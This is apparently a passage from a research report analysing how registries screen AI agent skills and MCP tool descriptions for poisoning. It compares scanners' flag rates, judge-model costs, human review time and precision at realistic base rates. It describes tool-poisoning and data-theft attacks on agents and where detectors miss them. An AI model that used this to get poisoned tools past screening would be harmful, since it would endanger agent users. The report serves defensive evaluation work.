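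Paying for a more capable model can't fix this, and neither can a longer prompt or a second opinion. If the honest and malicious versions of a tool have identical descriptions, a reviewer that reads only descriptions must flag both equally often, so its recall on these attacks equals its false-positive rate on the honest originals. To catch 90 per cent of the malicious tools, it would have to flag 90 per cent of the honest tools they imitate.

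The attacks do show up in network traffic. The team gave records of the traffic to several large models. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, caught many attacks but also flagged 28 and 27 per cent of harmless tools. ShieldNet, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters that the team had trained on such traffic, flagged 2.2 per cent of harmless tools and had an F1 score of 0.998. Most of the attack types in the test were in its training data, but it also scored at least 0.949 on three types that the team had left out.

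This kind of check has to run every time the agent uses a tool. GPT-5.2 needed an average of 14,200 input tokens per check, which cost nearly three cents at the mid-range price. A session with 20 tool calls would cost 57 cents, about five times as much as having a judge read Anthropic's 55,000-token tool list. ShieldNet's small model takes about a second per check on a single graphics card and sends no data to an outside company. But it can't detect theft by a remote server, because the server can pass on the user's data without that traffic crossing the user's machine.

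## What working registries and ecosystem scans show

ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, reviews agent skills rather than tool descriptions. But the number of skills it holds is close to the number of servers in the registry estimate, and its published scan results show how often a working registry's checks flag skills for further review.

### From a hash lookup to a judge that reads everything

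When OpenClaw announced that it would scan skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, it described these steps:

1. ClawHub's software packs the skill's files into an archive in a fixed way, along with the publisher's details and the version history.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the archive and looks the hash up at VirusTotal.
3. If VirusTotal already has a verdict from Code Insight, its model-based analysis, the software uses that verdict immediately.
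4. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini, reads the whole skill.
5. The software approves "benign" skills, puts a warning on "suspicious" ones and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones.
6. It scans all active skills again every day.

The hash covers the publisher's details and version history, so two publishers who upload identical files get different hashes. Code Insight therefore has to analyze some text again.

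The announcement gives no price or waiting time. It says that the scan runs asynchronously, so publishers don't have to wait for it, but not whether users can install a skill before the verdict arrives. The cost of the daily rescan depends on which steps it repeats. Looking up hashes and rerunning antivirus engines uses no tokens. Having a model reread all 67,453 skills in a May 2026 snapshot of ClawHub would cost between $27 and $2,100 a day with a single-prompt scanner, at the per-skill prices in the November comparison.

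By the end of that month, the process had changed. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes a version called ClawScan, in which VirusTotal, a set of static rules and NVIDIA's skillspector each examine a skill. A judge then weighs their results together with the skill's origin and moderation history. For 99.6 per cent of the skills the judge was GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, and smaller OpenAI models handled the rest. Only 25 of 67,478 skills lacked a verdict, so practically every skill went to the judge, and the scanners added evidence without reducing the number of skills it had to review.

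Koc and colleagues don't report the cost either, but it can be roughly estimated. The median skill that ClawScan labeled clean has 3,955 characters of instructions, or about 1,000 tokens. If each call took 2,000 input tokens and 1,100 tokens of reasoning and answer, one pass would cost about $1,000 at mid-range prices. Reading all 279 megabytes of bundled files would add only about $140. Output makes up most of that bill, and a high reasoning setting could easily multiply it.

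The only evidence on delay is indirect. VirusTotal had no result for 1,580 of the skills and an outdated one for another 233, together 2.7 per cent of the skills, and the paper alludes to a larger queue of pending scans earlier.

ClawScan flagged 206 skills as malicious and 25,504, or 37.8 per cent, as suspicious. If a person paid $50 an hour spent five minutes on each, checking the malicious ones would take 17 hours, and checking the suspicious ones would take 2,100 hours and cost about $106,000. Under the announced process, the software attaches warnings automatically and publishers can write in if they disagree, so much of the checking falls to publishers and users.

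The workload also varies widely. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 26,229 of the skills listed in June dated from March, about 850 a day. If ClawScan had marked 37.8 per cent of them suspicious, checking those would have taken 27 hours a day. Between late June and mid-July, ClawHub grew by only about 130 skills a day, and at the same flagging rate the checks would have taken about four hours a day.

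### Flag rates as escalation rates

Yang and colleagues, who ran the November comparison of skill detectors, also collected published audits from skillspector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, about 84,000 from each. The table combines the two tools' flag rates with those from the May data and treats each rate as the escalation rate of a first-stage filter. The last column assumes that people check the flags instead, at five minutes per flag.

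| Signal, for skills on ClawHub | Flag rate | Judge calls avoided | Hours to check flags, per 10,000 skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| skillspector, any finding | 91.4% | 8.6% | 762 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, any finding | 55.2% | 44.8% | 460 |
| Any of the three scanners in May | 52.8% | 47.2% | 440 |
| skillspector, advice not to install | 45.8% | 54.2% | 382 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, high risk or above | 28.0% | 72.0% | 233 |
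| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 92.3% | 65 |
| Static rules | 6.6% | 93.4% | 55 |

At mid-range prices, judging a 5,000-token skill costs 1.2 cents, so a filter that escalates 45.8 per cent of skills saves money only if it costs less than 0.65 cents per skill. A filter that escalates 91.4 per cent would have to cost less than 0.1 cents. Skillspector costs 0.3 cents with the cheapest model tested and at least a cent with the others, so it would save money only with the cheapest model, and only if the registry ignored its lesser findings. Most ClawHub skills are much shorter than 5,000 tokens and cheaper to judge, so even that saving might disappear.

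Many of skillspector's flags accurately describe harmless skills. One skill got the maximum risk score of 100 because it copies the user's meeting notes to local files with the user's own login. ClawScan rated it clean because it does this openly and for its stated purpose. Skillspector gave warnings for almost a third of the skills that ClawScan rated clean. Such warnings may help a user decide what access to grant, but they are a poor way to find attacks.

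### Scanners that rarely agree

ClawHub's three scanners rarely flag the same skills, so escalating only the skills they agree on would leave out most of the flagged ones. In the May data, 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner, and only 468 had flags from all three. The next table, calculated from the same data, shows how many of ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts the judge could still have reached if different filters had chosen which skills it reviewed.

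| Skills sent to the judge | Escalation rate | Malicious verdicts still possible, of 206 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by VirusTotal | 7.7% | 150 |
| Flagged by VirusTotal or the static rules | 13.5% | 154 |
| Flagged by any of the three | 52.8% | 156 |
| Flagged by at least two | 9.6% | 34 at most |

Adding skillspector to the other two scanners would have meant 26,527 more calls for two more malicious verdicts, but that comparison is unfair to skillspector. Koc and colleagues attribute its catching only 14 of the 206 to the kind of risk it looks for, but they also state that the other 192 had no skillspector result, so the data can't show how many it would have caught. VirusTotal's good showing is also partly circular, because the judge had seen its results before reaching verdicts.

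Fifty of the 206 had no flag from any scanner. The judge based those verdicts on each skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, which a filter that reads only the skill's files would not have.

Xiong and Zhang compared scanner results with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, marking any that deserved human review, whether malicious or merely careless. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the team could match exactly to an archive, so it may not represent the whole registry.

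| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model-based scanner | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% |
| Static rules | 21.7% | 74.8% |

At least one of these scanners flagged 44 per cent of the 276 skills. Sending the judge all the flagged skills would have covered only about 65 per cent of those that people thought needed review, based on a calculation from the published rates.

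Some apparent disagreement could come from scanners using different names for the same problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, tested this by putting four scanners' reports on 386 skills into one set of categories. Even then, 79.9 per cent of the attack mechanisms reported for a skill appeared in only one scanner's report. One skill in their study sends voice messages and passes an access token to a script as an argument. Snyk's scanner rated this a high risk and blocked the skill, while skillspector reported missing warnings but passed it. The other two scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

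### What scanners make of MCP servers

Flag rates for MCP servers are even higher. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on the MCPZoo collection, and the scanners flagged 96.89 per cent of servers as risky. When the team checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were genuine. A filter that sent every flagged server to the judge would avoid about 3 per cent of the judge's calls, saving $53 on the registry estimate's $1,718 pass. Scanning all 64,611 servers would therefore have to cost less than $53 to be worthwhile.

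Schipper's own index puts 63 per cent of servers in its lowest risk band. He argues that the two figures differ because scanners use different criteria for issuing warnings. He also points out that dashboards usually show unscanned servers in the same green as servers that passed. His index labels them "insufficient evidence" instead, a label that applied to 1,944 servers in September. A cascade needs the same distinction, because otherwise a tool would pass whenever the filter crashed or timed out on it.

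Precision also depends on what a rule looks for. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and found that 56 per cent were correct. Rules for narrow patterns, such as a software dependency without a fixed version, were right 79 to 93 per cent of the time. Rules whose accuracy depended on how the program later used a value were right 17 to 24 per cent of the time. A registry could act on findings from the narrow rules without further review and use the judge for cases that need context.

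Those scans cover much more than tool poisoning, and rules that look only for suspicious metadata can flag far less. Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, applied two such rules, which matched seven servers, or 0.6 per cent. None of the matches turned out to be an attack. Two were security tools whose descriptions quoted the phrases they search for, and another was a test case for a defence.

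At that rate the judge would cost almost nothing, but Lusk had tuned the rules to reduce false positives, and nobody knows how many attacks they missed. Even if they missed none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent after finding no attacks in 1,139 servers. If they caught only one attack in five, as Cisco's rules did in the test by Mattsson and colleagues, the limit rises to 1.3 per cent.

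A smaller audit, Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, had many more matches. It found 27 among 433 tools, and Cankurt considered six of them genuine concerns. All eight matches for "prompt injection" came from ordinary instructions to call one function before another.

### Machine hours and human seconds

Several teams have reported how long it takes to scan thousands of tools. All of them examined more than metadata, so their times and costs are higher than those of a judge that reads only descriptions.

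In a 2025 study of how attackers could chain legitimate tools together, Zhao and colleagues needed 255 machine hours to check 12,230 tools, or 75 seconds each. A model first read each server's tool descriptions and flagged tools that could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. The team's software then ran the flagged tools in a real agent by simulating a keyboard and mouse. At the same speed, one machine would need about 500 days to check the 581,499 tools in the registry estimate.

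People checked the model's work at both stages. Checking its reading of the descriptions took 71 hours, an average of 21 seconds per tool. Simple tools took about 10 seconds and complicated ones 50 to 60. Checking the test runs took 143 hours. The paper reports this as 42 seconds per tool, averaged over all 12,230 tools, but the first stage had identified only 5,666 as potentially risky. If people checked only those, the average was about 91 seconds. Three reviewers worked independently, and the paper doesn't specify whether the hours cover all three.

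These times suggest that five minutes per flag may be too high for short tool descriptions. The next table applies shorter times to the 5,800 false alarms in the registry estimate:

| Time per flag | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 480 | $24,000 |
| 91 seconds | 147 | $7,300 |
| 21 seconds | 34 | $1,700 |

A human reviewer who takes 21 seconds costs about as much as the mid-range judge. But Zhao and colleagues' reviewers were confirming what a tool can do, with the model's summary and reasoning in front of them. Deciding whether an odd instruction is an attack probably takes longer, especially if the reviewer has to look at the server's code or contact its developer.

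SCAN-MCP, which Zha and colleagues built to find exploitable tools and chains of tools, reads source code. Its first stage finds the code behind each tool, which took 10.09 seconds and cost 0.7 cents per tool with ten parallel threads. The team measured this on up to 5,000 tools and extrapolated to 10.5 days and $631 for its collection of 90,200. This stage comes before any search for weaknesses and costs more than twice as much per tool as a complete description review in the registry estimate.

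Checking for dangerous combinations of tools takes more time and money on larger servers because the number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. On a server with 22 tools, SCAN-MCP had 462 pairs to check, at 0.44 seconds and 0.04 cents each, for a total of about three minutes and 19 cents. A server with 300 tools, like the largest in Afsar's sample, would have 89,700 pairs, and checking them would take about 11 hours and $37.

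On 100 servers, filtering the model's proposals before people checked them cut the number of reported problems from 519 to 150. People confirmed 168 problems without the filters and 124 with them, so the filters removed 325 false alarms but also 44 real problems.

A second review can add little when the same model does it. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser had an agent built on Gemini search the code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. When they asked the same model to assess its findings critically, it rejected only about one in seven, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining findings and kept only 438, of which people confirmed 93. The two checks also differed in ways other than the model.

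### How rare malicious items are

Published estimates of how many items are malicious range from none to almost 12 per cent.

| What researchers counted | Found | Examined | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious skills in an early audit of ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Skills that ClawScan called malicious | 206 | 67,453 | 0.31% |
| Skills that researchers confirmed as malicious | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
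| The same skills after a second check | 95 | 98,380 | 0.10% |
| Servers that a scanner flagged for tool poisoning | – | 83 | 5.5% |
| Servers with suspicious descriptions | 18 | 67,057 | 0.03% |
| Servers with confirmed tool poisoning | 0 | 1,139 | 0% |

Timing probably explains much of the range for skills. Koi Research's early audit uncovered a campaign in which attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to a registry that was still small. The later counts come from much larger collections, and ClawHub had started blocking malicious skills by the May snapshot. A registry with a very low average rate can therefore still face a sudden wave of attacks.

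Scan results also depend on how skills are labeled. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that an earlier team had confirmed as malicious and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 of the others benign and the rest either risky without bad intent or too unclear to classify.

The 5.5 per cent figure for servers is a scanner's output, while Lusk's zero is the count after a person checked every match. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, Hasan and others got the 5.5 per cent from a random sample of 83 servers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş accept it as evidence that the problem exists, but not as a precise estimate. No whole number of servers out of 83 gives 5.5 per cent, but four out of 73 does, so perhaps ten scans failed. If the result was four out of 73, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent, even if every flag were correct.

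Schipper reports that Li and Gao's study of six registries found 18 suspicious descriptions. That figure is probably closer to the truth for public catalogues, but it may be too low because it leaves out any attacks their tool missed.

### Precision at realistic rates

At rates like these, SkillGate's precision would be far below the 87.5 per cent of its benchmark. With 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and the benchmark's recall of 76.9 per cent and false-positive rate of 1.13 per cent, the calculation is:

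```text
malicious skills caught:   157 × 0.769      =   121
harmless skills flagged:   98,223 × 0.0113  = 1,110
precision:                 121 / 1,231      =   9.8%
```

Precision falls to 6 per cent with Yang and colleagues' stricter count of 95, and rises to 17 per cent with ClawScan's 0.31 per cent.

Clearing the 1,110 false alarms would take 93 hours at five minutes each and cost about $4,600. Checking all 1,231 flags would take 51 minutes and cost $43 per malicious skill caught, which is cheap even though nine in ten flags are wrong. If skillspector advised against installation at the rate in ClawHub's audits, it would flag about 45,000 of the same skills. Checking those would take 3,750 hours in total and cost about $1,200 per malicious skill, even if skillspector caught all 157.

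SkillGate's false-positive rate might be higher in a real registry. If it rose to 10 per cent, people would have to clear about 9,800 false alarms, and each malicious skill caught would cost $340.

Poisoned tool descriptions are even harder to find. At Li and Gao's rate, about 17 of the 64,611 servers in the registry estimate would have a suspicious description. If each has one poisoned tool, a judge with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would catch about 16 of them and raise 5,800 false alarms, so only 0.3 per cent of its flags would be correct. At five minutes per flag, human review would take 31 hours and cost about $1,600 for each poisoned tool found. At 21 seconds per flag, it would take just over two hours and cost $110.
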